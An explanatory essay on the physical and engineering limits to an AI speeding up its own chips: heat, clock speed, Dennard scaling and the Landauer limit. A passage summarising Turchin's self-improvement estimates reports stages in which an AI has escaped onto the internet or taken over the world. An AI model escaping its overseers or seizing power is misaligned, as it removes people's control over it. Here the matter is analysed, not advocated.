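# How much faster can an AI make its own hardware? Heat limits and the gains from better chips

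## What would it mean for an AI to speed up its own hardware?

An artificial intelligence is a program that runs on chips, and its speed depends on both the program and the chips. Writers on self-improving AI mostly focus on the program, such as a system that finds better ways to learn or rewrites its own code. A faster chip would also speed up the AI with no change to its code, and an AI that is good at engineering could in principle help design that chip.

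Heat limits how much an AI could speed up its own chips. Each computing step on today's chips turns some electrical energy into heat, and a chip that takes more steps per second has more heat to get rid of. How much an AI could gain from faster chips therefore depends partly on physics and partly on engineering. It also depends a good deal on what "faster" means.

### Transistors, clock cycles and FLOPs

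A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a circuit that follows a simple rule, such as turning its output on only when both inputs are on. They then combine many of these circuits into a larger one that adds or multiplies. A large AI chip holds tens of billions of transistors.

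Switches take a moment to settle, and their output is unreliable until they do. So nearly all chips use a clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls at a steady rate. Each rise and fall is one clock cycle, in which the circuits take one step. The clock frequency is the number of cycles per second. At 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles per second, a cycle lasts half a nanosecond, long enough for light to travel about 15 centimetres.

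A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits plus an exponent. The energy it uses depends on how many bits each number takes up. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide for programmers, puts one of Google's AI chips, the TPU v5p, at about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. At a clock speed of one or two billion cycles per second, the chip has to finish 250,000 to 500,000 FLOPs per cycle, which it does by running many arithmetic circuits in parallel.

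A chip can do more work without a faster clock by doing more in each cycle. *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units* (2018) gives rough figures for these gains. An ordinary processor handles about one instruction per cycle, or about ten if it has circuits that work on several numbers at once. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, handles about 10,000. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU) had a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, so it could do 65,536 small multiply-and-add operations per cycle.

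### Twice the cores or twice the clock

Take a chip with a single core, meaning one unit that works through instructions on its own, and let it complete one step per cycle at 1 gigahertz. Give it a chain of reasoning a billion steps long, in which every step needs the result of the step before. The chain takes one second. Then compare two upgrades:

| Chip | One chain | Two separate chains | Peak steps per second |
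|---|---|---|---|
| One core at 1 GHz | 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 billion |
| Two cores at 1 GHz | 1 second | 1 second | 2 billion |
| One core at 2 GHz | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 2 billion |

The second core doesn't speed up the single chain, because the next step can't start until the first core has finished the current one. Only the faster clock raised *serial speed*, which is how quickly a chip carries out one chain of dependent steps. Both upgrades doubled *throughput*, which is the total number of operations per second, including those done in parallel, so the two chips have the same peak figure on a data sheet.

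*Energy efficiency* is the number of operations per joule, and neither upgrade improves it. If every chip uses the same energy per step, the chain uses the same total energy on each, but the 2 GHz core gives off that heat in half the time. In practice, the 2 GHz core also uses more energy per step, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Efficiency can also rise without any gain in speed. Halving the energy per step at the same clock speed still leaves the chain taking a second. Where heat is the constraint, though, better efficiency lets a designer add cores or raise the clock within the same heat budget.

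Most real work is a mixture of steps that must wait for each other and steps that needn't. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the result. If a fraction *s* of the work is strictly serial and *n* processors share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If 5 percent of the work has to be done serially, a thousand processors make it just under 20 times faster, and even a million can't make it more than 20 times faster.

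### How much of an AI's work is one long chain?

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles together may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the easy ones.

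Formally, Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm). They call all other problems inherently serial, and hypothesise that these include simulating many colliding bodies, making a sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions. The argument rests on a conjecture that complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case, and they concede that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the answer. They still conclude that future progress depends partly on hardware with high clock rates, as well as on more parallel chips.

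Language models show the problem in a concrete form. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The arithmetic inside a single token is hugely parallel, but a model that reasons its way through a problem in text is still following one chain. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how fast that chain can go when *N* chips share the work. With one simplification (that reading the model out of memory takes at least as long as the arithmetic), his basic formula comes to

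time per token ≈ 2*Lkt*(√*N* − 1) + *M*/(*NB*)

The first term is the time the chips spend waiting for each other. In it, *L* is the number of layers in the model, *k* is the number of times per layer that the chips must pool their results, and *t* is the delay of one hop between neighbours. This term grows with *N*. In the second term, *M* is the size of the model in bytes and *B* is the rate at which one chip reads its memory. This term shrinks as *N* grows, because the chips share the reading. There is therefore a best number of chips, and adding more slows the stream of text.

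Erdil's fuller model estimates the top speed of one stream for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on three successive generations of Nvidia GPU. If cost is ignored, the top speed is 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of about 45 percent over two generational steps. Over the same two steps, the number of GPUs needed to reach top speed fell from 102 to 24. These modelled figures suggest that chip progress can improve the two kinds of speed unevenly.

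Handling one request at a time also leaves much of a GPU idle, so companies that sell access to models serve many users at once. *Text Compression for Efficient Language Generation* (2025) timed generation for single requests and for batches of 32, and the speed-ups differed. The paper explains that latency limits the speed of a single short request, while a batch makes better use of the chip.

Speculative decoding partly gets around the need to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks them all in one parallel pass and keeps those that pass. Erdil finds that if 80 percent of drafted tokens are accepted, this can roughly halve the time per token at the same cost in realistic cases. So software can sometimes turn spare throughput into serial speed, but the gain is limited because each wrong guess sends the process back to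 the point where the draft failed.

### Improving once, or improving in a loop

An AI that gets better chips has improved itself, but not necessarily recursively. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, defines self-improvement as an agent changing itself to reach its goal better, and recursive self-improvement as a series of such changes in which the results of earlier ones help produce later ones. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, describes a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better".

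If an AI moves to chips that run it twice as fast and uses the extra speed to answer customers' questions, its speed doubles once. If it uses the extra speed to design the next chip, and that chip arrives sooner or turns out better as a result, each gain contributes to the next. Yampolskiy notes that theorists expect a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, but he also says that the possibility of such software remains unproven and that any program needs hardware, which has strict physical limits. Turchin's estimates cover the gains from single rounds of better chips, not whether repeated rounds could lead to runaway improvement.

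### Turchin's four routes

Turchin describes a self-improving AI as a stack of levels, from hardware at the bottom to the system's final goal at the top, and asks what the AI could gain at each. He finds four ways to improve at the hardware level. The second column below shows the kind of speed each one raises, a classification he doesn't make.

| Route | What it mainly raises | Gain he expects | Obstacles he names |
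|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serial computation | Serial speed | 2–5 times at most, in the early stages | Heat dissipation; the Landauer limit |
| More hardware | Throughput | Perhaps 100–1,000 times or more | Connecting the machines; splitting up the work |
| Specialised accelerators | Throughput and energy efficiency | 100–1,000 times | At least a month's delay; access to chip factories and money |
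| A new kind of component | Possibly all three | None stated in his text | Needs an AI far beyond human civilisation |

The Landauer limit is the physical minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit of information. He uses "a new kind of component" to mean a change like the one from vacuum tubes to transistors, and he has molecular nanotechnology or quantum computing in mind for the next one.

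Turchin expects only a small early gain in serial speed because processors already run about as fast as human design and economics allow. Going further, he writes, may take long and expensive research into materials, which an AI couldn't do until it was at least a "mild superintelligence", by which he means something like the combined intelligence of humanity. That threshold looks too high, since people already do materials research without being superintelligent. A better reason to expect a small gain appears elsewhere in the same paper, where Turchin notes that experiments on the physical world are slow because some processes run at fixed speeds. An AI that thought ten times faster would still have to wait for those processes to finish.

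The same pessimism about serial speed appears in *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?*, a question posted to an online forum. The post separates single-threaded performance (one chain of instructions at a time) from parallel processing and asserts that modern processors have already hit a limit on single-threaded performance, though it allows for significant gains from chips built for one application.

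Turchin's factor of 100 for accelerators looks too generous. His example is Google's TPU, for which he cites Sato and Young (2017), *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*. Google claimed that the chip ran trained neural networks at 15 to 30 times the speed of contemporary GPUs and ordinary processors, with 30 to 80 times the operations per watt. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reported an objection from Justin Johnson, then a PhD student at Stanford, that Google had compared the TPU with a GPU two generations old. Using the advertised figures for a current GPU, he estimated that the TPU was about 1.9 times faster and 6.5 times more energy-efficient. A factor of 100 may be fair for a program that starts out on an ordinary processor, but an AI that runs on GPUs or TPUs already has most of that gain.

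### How hardware enters the combined estimate

Turchin then multiplies the levels together. In a table, he guesses the size of each kind of improvement at each stage of an AI's development. For an AI that has escaped onto the internet but holds little power, the hardware entries are 3 for serial speed, 1,000 to millions for more hardware and 100 for accelerators. Serial speed rises to 100 only for an AI that has taken over the world. New components also first appear at that stage, with an entry of 100.

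He puts the product of all the entries for a young AI at around 10³³, but says it "can't be taken as a meaningful prediction". At the low end of his ranges, hardware contributes a factor of 3 × 1,000 × 100, or 300,000. Most of the rest comes from learning, extra copies and resources, and changes to the AI's subgoals. A version he calls conservative assumes no recursion and only a doubling at each of about 30 levels. That gives 2³⁰, or roughly a billion, of which the four hardware routes together contribute a factor of 16.

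Both versions assume that gains on different levels multiply. For hardware, he has some evidence from work on game-playing programs, where adding processor cores and speeding up the processor at the same time gave the product of the two separate effects. But much of a game-tree search can be done in parallel. On a strictly serial chain of steps, a thousand times more hardware gives no speedup, and the 300,000 falls to about 3.

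The smallest of the young AI's three hardware numbers determines how soon the AI finishes a long line of thought, and it also has the least support. Turchin names heat and the Landauer limit as the obstacles to serial speed, but he doesn't calculate a factor of 2, 5, or any other number from either of them. The range is an assertion that needs testing against what chips can do.

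## Why does heat, and not the transistor, set the speed of a chip?

How much extra heat a faster chip gives off follows from a short formula for its power, nearly all of which turns into heat.

### Where a chip's heat comes from

Nearly all chips today use CMOS, which builds circuits from two complementary types of silicon transistor. The smallest circuits are called logic gates. One type of transistor connects a gate's output to the supply voltage, which represents a 1, and the other type connects it to ground, which represents a 0. The simplest gate, the inverter, has one transistor of each type and turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1.

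A gate's output connects to a wire and the control terminals of the next transistors. These store charge, so together they act as a capacitor, and the output doesn't count as a 1 until enough charge has flowed in.

Charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes a charge of *CV*. The supply delivers that charge at voltage *V*, so it provides an energy of *CV*². The capacitor stores half of this energy, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor and wire. When the output returns to 0, the stored half drains to ground and also becomes heat. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni show in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations* that the heat from charging doesn't depend on the resistance of the path. A transistor that conducts better therefore charges the capacitor sooner but produces the same amount of heat.

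For a whole chip, the power is

*P* = *αCV*²*f* + *VI*

where

- *C* is the combined capacitance of the chip's transistors and wires;
- *V* is the supply voltage;
- *f* is the clock frequency;
- *α* is the activity factor, the average fraction of the capacitance that charges and discharges in one clock cycle (below 0.5 in typical digital circuits);
- *I* is the leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are supposed to be off.

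The first term is switching power. The second is leakage power, which the chip uses even when its clock has stopped.

An Intel desktop processor from 2011, the Core i7 2600K, had 1.16 billion transistors and used 95 watts at 3.4 GHz. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni assume that a quarter of the transistors switch in each cycle, on average. That gives about 10¹⁸ switches per second, at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each. They estimate that the transistor itself accounts for only about a third of this energy. Most of the rest goes into wires and leakage.

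### What a faster clock costs

At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency doubles the switching power. Once the gates are switching as fast as they can at that voltage, a faster clock requires a higher voltage.

The reason is that a gate's delay is roughly the charge it has to move, *CV*, divided by the current its transistors carry. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a set of lecture slides, gives that current as proportional to (*V* − *V*ₜ)². Here *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on. The highest workable clock frequency is therefore

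*f* ∝ (*V* − *V*ₜ)²/*V*

When *V* is much larger than *V*ₜ, the right-hand side is close to *V*, so the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency. Switching power is proportional to *V*²*f*, so it rises as *f*³. Doubling the frequency therefore requires doubling the voltage. Each switch then uses four times the energy, and there are twice as many switches per second, so the power is eight times higher. A chain of dependent steps finishes in half the time but uses four times as much energy.

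By the same rule, a core at half the clock speed uses an eighth of the power, so two such cores match the throughput of one full-speed core with a quarter of the power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes this as the most common way to gain performance without using more energy. It does not help a single chain of steps, which takes twice as long on a half-speed core. Within a fixed heat budget, then, raising throughput is much easier than raising serial speed.

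The cube rule is an approximation that can overestimate or underestimate the power needed for a faster clock. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the threshold is 0.3 volts. By the formula above, doubling the clock takes about 1.52 volts rather than 2, and the power rises about 4.6 times rather than 8. In very short transistors, however, the electrons approach a top speed, so the current rises more nearly in proportion to *V* − *V*ₜ than to its square. If it were exactly proportional, no voltage could raise the clock by more than 43 percent from the same starting point. Real transistors fall between these cases, and too high a voltage also damages them.

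Horowitz and colleagues calculated the trade-off between energy and speed for an inverter in a manufacturing process from the mid-2000s, choosing the best threshold voltage for each supply voltage. The extra energy needed for a small gain in speed was about 60 times greater at 1 volt than at 0.55 volts. Under the cube rule, it would be less than twice as great.

The rule also fails at low speeds, because the voltage can't keep falling with the clock speed. Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, puts the lowest workable supply voltage at about 0.2 volts. Once the voltage stops falling, switching power drops only in proportion to the frequency. The chip also leaks current the whole time, so a slower step loses more energy to leakage.

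### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chips got much faster without their heat rising as much as it otherwise would have, because their transistors were shrinking. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard described what would happen if every dimension of a transistor, and its voltages, shrank by the same factor *S*. When *S* = 2, the length, the width, the thickness of the insulating layer, the supply voltage and the threshold voltage all halve. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, because the voltage and the distance it acts across shrink by the same factor.

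Kogge works through what follows:

1. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/*S*²)/(1/*S*), or 1/*S*.
2. Voltage and current both fall by *S*, so the transistor's resistance stays the same. Delay is resistance times capacitance, so it falls by *S* and the clock can run *S* times faster.
3. The energy per switch, *CV*², falls by *S*³.
4. The power per transistor is the energy per switch times the clock frequency, so it falls by *S*²
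5. The area per transistor also falls by *S*², so the power per square centimetre doesn't change.

The table compares this with a shrink in which the clock still speeds up but the voltage stays where it was.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Same voltage, clock still rises |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1/*S* | 1 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/*S* | 1/*S* |
| Clock frequency | *S* | *S* |
| Energy per switch | 1/*S*³ | 1/*S* |
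| Power per transistor | 1/*S*² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | *S*² | *S*² |
| Power density | 1 | *S*² |

Each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, used to shrink transistors to about 0.7 times their previous length, which makes *S* about 1.4. Under Dennard's rule, each node doubled the number of transistors in a given area and let them run 40 percent faster with the same heat output. Serial speed rose by a factor of *S*, while throughput and energy efficiency both rose by a factor of *S*³. Ten nodes would make the clock 32 times faster.

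Designers didn't follow the rule closely. Horowitz and colleagues report that designers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while transistors shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. They could do this because the industry was switching to CMOS from an older technology that used about ten times as much power. The voltage then fell roughly in step with transistor size until the 130-nanometre node in the early 2000s.

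But clock speed also doubled with each generation, instead of rising by the 40 percent that Dennard's rule allowed. Designers got the extra speed from better circuits and deeper pipelines, which split each instruction into more, shorter stages. Over the period, power density rose about thirtyfold.

Some of that extra clock speed did little for a single chain of steps. If a designer cuts an instruction into twice as many stages, the clock can run almost twice as fast, but the instruction takes twice as many cycles. A later instruction that needs the result waits about as long as before. The rise in clock frequency before 2004 therefore overstates the rise in serial speed.

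### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule needs the threshold voltage to fall along with everything else, and leakage prevents that. A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier. Heat gives electrons a random spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. Their share is proportional to

e^(−*qV*ₜ/*kT*)

where *q* is the charge of an electron, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. To cut leakage tenfold, a designer has to raise the threshold by (*kT*/*q*) ln 10, which is about 60 millivolts at room temperature. That is the best an ordinary transistor can do. Horowitz and colleagues give a figure of roughly 160 millivolts for a hundredfold cut, or 80 millivolts for each factor of ten.

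The value of *kT*/*q* depends only on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it. If a transistor with a threshold of 0.4 volts is shrunk by half under Dennard's rule, its threshold falls to 0.2 volts. Leakage current rises tenfold for every 80 millivolts the threshold drops, so it increases about 300 times. The shrink also puts four times as many leaking transistors in the same area.

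With the threshold voltage fixed, lowering the supply voltage slows the chip, because speed depends on the gap between the two. Some of the leakage on fast chips is deliberate, since a lower threshold increases leakage but allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of the switching power.

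Kogge lists two more obstacles. The insulating layer had become about four atoms thick, so electrons could tunnel through it. The memory cells on a chip also become unreliable at low voltage.

Engineers have often worked around limits that looked firm. Markov gives the example of the 193-nanometre laser light that prints circuit patterns on silicon. A standard optics formula puts the smallest feature it can print at about 69 nanometres, but chipmakers used it to make chips at the 14-nanometre node. New insulating materials also eased the thin-layer problem. The 60-millivolt figure is harder to avoid because it follows from the temperature and how the transistor works, so lowering it requires either a colder chip or a different kind of switch.

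Kogge estimates that the supply voltage fell as 1/*S*^0.7 before 2004 and as 1/*S*^0.2 afterwards. If the clock rose by a factor of *S* with each node, power density would grow by about 23 percent per node at the earlier rate and 74 percent at the later one. Chips were already close to the limit of their cooling, so the clock had to stop rising.

### The clock record

The break shows clearly in a list of processors that Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni compiled. These are five of them:

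| Processor | Year | Clock | Transistors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium | 1994 | 0.1 GHz | 3.1 million | 10 W |
| AMD Athlon | 2000 | 1.2 GHz | 22 million | 66 W |
| Intel Pentium 4 Extreme Edition | 2003 | 3.2 GHz | 55 million | 115 W |
| Intel Core 2 Extreme QX9770 | 2008 | 3.2 GHz | 800 million | 136 W |
| AMD FX-8150 | 2011 | 3.6 GHz | 2 billion | 125 W |

Clock speed rose 32-fold in the nine years to 2003. Over the next eight years it rose by only about an eighth, while the number of transistors rose 36-fold. Desktop processors have since reached about 6 GHz in short bursts, still less than double the 2003 speed.

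Markov reports that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. The semiconductor industry had officially forecast 10 GHz processors at the 45-nanometre node, but the chips released ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Manufacturers used their extra transistors to add cores instead. Kogge finds the same change in the world's ten fastest supercomputers, where clock speeds levelled off or fell after 2004 and the number of cores rose sharply.

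Mark Horowitz of Stanford said in a talk that desktop and server chips hit a power limit of around 100 watts in the mid-2000s, according to a trade-paper report, *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014). In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014), Horowitz identifies power, not the number of transistors, as the main limit on further performance.

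Many chips now have more transistors than they can run at once. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". Markov cites an extrapolation that 99 percent of a chip would soon have to stay dark, though he notes that designers can run more of the chip at a lower speed.

The transistors themselves kept getting faster after the clock stalled. Kogge fitted a curve to the industry's figures for the delay of an inverter:

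delay in picoseconds ≈ 0.04 × (feature size in nanometres)^1.37

The curve gives about 19 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at 90 nanometres and about 5 at 32, so gates became roughly four times faster while clock speed hardly rose. Some of the industry's figures were forecasts, and the real gain may have been smaller. Even so, if transistor speed had been limiting the clock, clock speed should have risen with it.

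### From one transistor to one clock cycle

On the same curve, an inverter with 10-nanometre features takes about one picosecond to switch, while a clock cycle at 3.4 GHz lasts 294 picoseconds. Most of the difference comes from the many steps that have to happen in sequence within a cycle.

A gate in a working circuit has to charge a wire and several other gates, so it takes longer to switch than an inverter with almost nothing attached. For a modern chip, 8 picoseconds per gate is a reasonable round figure. Many operations also need gates to switch one after another. When a circuit adds two numbers, for example, a carry from the lowest digit can affect the highest, and the signal passes through many gates in sequence. Twenty gates in a row take 160 picoseconds.

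The longer wires might add 60 picoseconds. At the end of the cycle, a storage circuit has to capture the result, and designers leave a margin for gates that came out of the factory slower than average. Together these might add about 60 more, for a total of about 280 picoseconds. The shares vary a lot between designs, but a chip whose switches take one picosecond can easily have a cycle of a few hundred.

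Wires account for a growing share of the delay. According to Kogge's slides, shrinking a wire's width and thickness by a factor of *S* raises its resistance per millimetre by *S*², while its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same. A wire's delay depends on the product of the two, so a plain wire of fixed length gets *S*² times slower. A short wire that shrinks along with its circuit keeps the same delay, while the gates around it get faster.

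Designers break long wires into segments and place gates called repeaters between them to boost the signal. Markov reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of all gates in high-performance chips, and that wires overtook gates as the main source of delay after about 2000. A signal could no longer cross the chip in one cycle. Even light travels only 6 centimetres, about twice the width of a large chip, in 200 picoseconds.

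A faster transistor therefore shortens only part of the clock cycle. Experimental transistors already switch much faster than those in ordinary processors, but in a chip built from them, signals would still have to travel along long wires. The chip would also produce more heat if it ran at a faster clock and used the same energy per switch.

Distance also limits how far parallel hardware can make up for a slow clock. Markov singles out a 1988 result by David Fisher as one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing. Suppose a calculation takes *T* steps on one processor, and a designer spreads it over as many processors as will help. Because signals travel at a finite speed, a flat chip still needs on the order of *T*^(1/3) steps, and a three-dimensional chip needs on the order of *T*^(1/4). If *T* is a trillion, that is roughly 10,000 steps on the flat chip and 1,000 on the three-dimensional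 one. These estimates ignore constant factors, and the three-dimensional figure assumes an unlimited number of layers. Markov writes that stacks of two or three layers mainly bring other benefits, such as faster input and output.

### A switch at the physical minimum

All of this concerns silicon transistors, which use far more energy than physics requires. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor on the 2011 Intel chip uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, roughly 35,000 times as much.

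Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, asked how small and fast a switch could be if it ran at the Landauer limit. In their model, an electron represents a 0 on one side of an energy barrier and a 1 on the other. The barrier has to be at least *kT* ln 2 high, because at that height the electron has a 50 percent chance of crossing by accident and its position no longer stores a bit.

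They then used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, and how quickly a system with a given energy can change. If *E* is the switching energy, *m* is the mass of an electron and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, then

smallest size ≈ ħ/√(2*mE*) ≈ 1.5 nanometres

shortest switching time ≈ ħ/*E* ≈ 0.04 picoseconds

About 4.7 × 10¹³ of these switches would fit on a square centimetre. If all of them switched as fast as they could, they would use about 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, which is the number of switches times the energy of each, divided by the switching time. Because an electron can tunnel through a thin barrier, the barrier has to be higher. With that correction, Zhirnov and colleagues get 5 to 10 million watts.

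By their figures, a light bulb filament gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre and the surface of the sun about 6,000. Nvidia's H100 GPU uses up to 700 watts over an area of 814 square millimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre.

Zhirnov and colleagues conclude that designers will have to trade speed against density. They take several hundred watts per square centimetre as the practical limit of known cooling methods for a flat chip. Suppose the limit is 370 watts, a ten-thousandth of the 3.7 million. A designer could keep every switch and run them all 10,000 times slower, at about 2.7 GHz, which is close to the clock speed of present chips, or keep the full speed and use only one switch in 10,000.

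The sparser chip would suit an AI that needs to finish one long chain of steps quickly. It would still have nearly five billion switches per square centimetre, about half the transistor density of an H100. On heat alone, the thought experiment allows for a chip thousands of times faster than today's, so it doesn't show that serial speed is near a physical limit.

Other limits would take up much of that room. A switch with a 50 percent error rate is useless, and Zhirnov and colleagues say a practical one needs much more energy than the minimum. At a hundred times the energy, the same cooling would allow only a hundredth as many switches per second. Distance would also limit speed more than it does now, because light covers only about a hundredth of a millimetre in 0.04 picoseconds.

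Craig Lent and his colleagues at Notre Dame disputed the model in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic scaling* (2006). They were working on circuits in which charge shifts within a molecule instead of flowing through a transistor. They argued that the formula for the smallest size treats all of the electron's energy as energy of motion, which would be correct only if there were no barrier, and the barrier is what makes the device a switch. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007) answered in a published comment that their *E* does refer to energy of motion, which has to stay below the height of the barrier. In a reply published with the comment, Lent pointed out that chemists had already made molecular switches smaller than 1.5 nanometres.

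Lent seems to be right about the size, but that doesn't solve the heat problem for a dense, fast chip. By Lent's own account, a smaller switch needs a higher barrier. If each switch releases heat equal to the height of its barrier, as Zhirnov and Cavin assume, packing in smaller switches makes the heat worse.

The more important disagreement is over that assumption. Both sides accept that the barrier must be higher than *kT* ln 2. Lent argues that a circuit can avoid losing that energy each time by lowering the barrier before moving the electron. Zhirnov and Cavin reply that lowering a barrier means charging or discharging a capacitor, and that some energy always escapes through electrical resistance. Lent compares this loss to friction in an engine. Engineers can't eliminate it, but they can keep reducing it, usually by running the circuit more slowly. If he is right, the power density in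 the thought experiment isn't physically unavoidable, although it will be hard to avoid in a chip designed for maximum speed.

### Quantum speed limits

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can compute, regardless of cooling. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system whose average energy is *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least

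*t* = *h*/(4*E*)

to change into a completely distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. More energy allows faster changes. For the 10⁻¹⁶ joules of a switch on the 2011 Intel chip, the minimum is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, roughly 600,000 times shorter than a picosecond. At the Landauer limit it is about 0.06 picoseconds, close to the switching time that Zhirnov and colleagues estimated.

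In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied this result to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that could use all the energy in its own mass. It could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its contents would reach hundreds of millions of degrees. Markov notes that Lloyd's bounds would allow about 150 more years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He calls such bounds too loose to limit any practical computer.

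The Margolus–Levitin limit also concerns the energy a system contains, which can be much more than the energy it gives off as heat. A chip could therefore operate well within the limit and still produce enough heat to melt.

For ordinary switches, random thermal motion sets a higher minimum energy than quantum mechanics does. According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a switch that takes one picosecond needs at least 0.004 electronvolts (eV; 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) to satisfy the uncertainty principle, but 0.05 to 0.1 eV to stand out from thermal noise at room temperature. By these figures, the quantum minimum is higher only for switching times below about 0.04 to 0.08 picoseconds, which are thousands of times shorter than the clock cycle of a present-day chip.

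## What is the least heat a computation must give off?

If each step of a computation gave off less heat, a chip could take more steps per second with the same cooling. Physics sets a minimum for that heat only when a step destroys information. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at room temperature. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) write in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that modern computers use about a billion times the limit. That is roughly right for a whole arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit FLOP at full speed, or about 250 million times the limit.

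Better engineering could close part of this gap. The rest comes from things a practical chip needs but an idealised bit doesn't, such as reliable switches, wires and a reasonable speed.

### Erasing one bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the minimum in 1961. To see where it comes from, imagine a box that holds one gas molecule and has a partition across the middle. The molecule represents a 0 when it is on the left and a 1 when it is on the right. A machine that erases the bit has to leave the molecule on the left, wherever it started:

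1. The machine removes the partition, so the molecule can wander through the whole box.
2. It slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the piston reaches the middle.
3. It puts the partition back and withdraws the piston.

One molecule in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*v*, so halving the volume takes *kT* ln 2 of work. The molecule ends up at the same temperature and stores none of this energy, so all of it leaves through the walls as heat.

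Even a better-designed machine can't erase a bit without adding entropy to its surroundings. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Charles Bennett, 2011; first published in 2003) gives the general argument. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. Erasure turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere outside the bit, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least *k* ln 2, which at temperature *T* usually means *kT* ln 2 of heat.

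The same applies whenever two different states of a computer lead to the same next state. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so once the inputs are gone, nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it.

Bennett distinguishes random data from known data. Erasing a random bit moves disorder from the bit to the surroundings, and a machine could in principle reverse the exchange. But the data inside a computer isn't random, because it follows from the computer's inputs. Erasing it adds disorder to the surroundings without removing any from the data. A programmer can avoid this waste by rewriting the program so that every step can be undone, an approach called reversible computing, which chips on sale today don't use.

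### Objections to the principle

Much of the argument over Landauer's principle concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches individual molecules and uses what it sees to turn heat into work. In the one-molecule version, the demon inserts a partition, checks which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push a piston outwards. It gains *kT* ln 2 of work each time, which appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer is that the demon must erase its memory before the next round, which uses up the gain.

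The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to design a demon that never erases anything. It follows one of two sets of instructions, depending on where the molecule is. The instructions for the right-hand side end by changing a memory known to contain "right" into "left", which is reversible because the demon knows what it is changing. Bennett replies that both sets of instructions then return to the same starting point. After that, nothing in the demon's state shows which set it followed, so this merging loses information and the demon must give off heat there.

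The philosopher Orly Shenker proposed a set of gears that would return a key to its neutral position from either side with the same turn. Bennett replied that real gears always have some slack. When the two paths meet, the key can suddenly rattle over twice its previous range. This raises its entropy by *k* ln 2 without producing any useful work, and the gears then have to do work to squeeze the key back into its original range.

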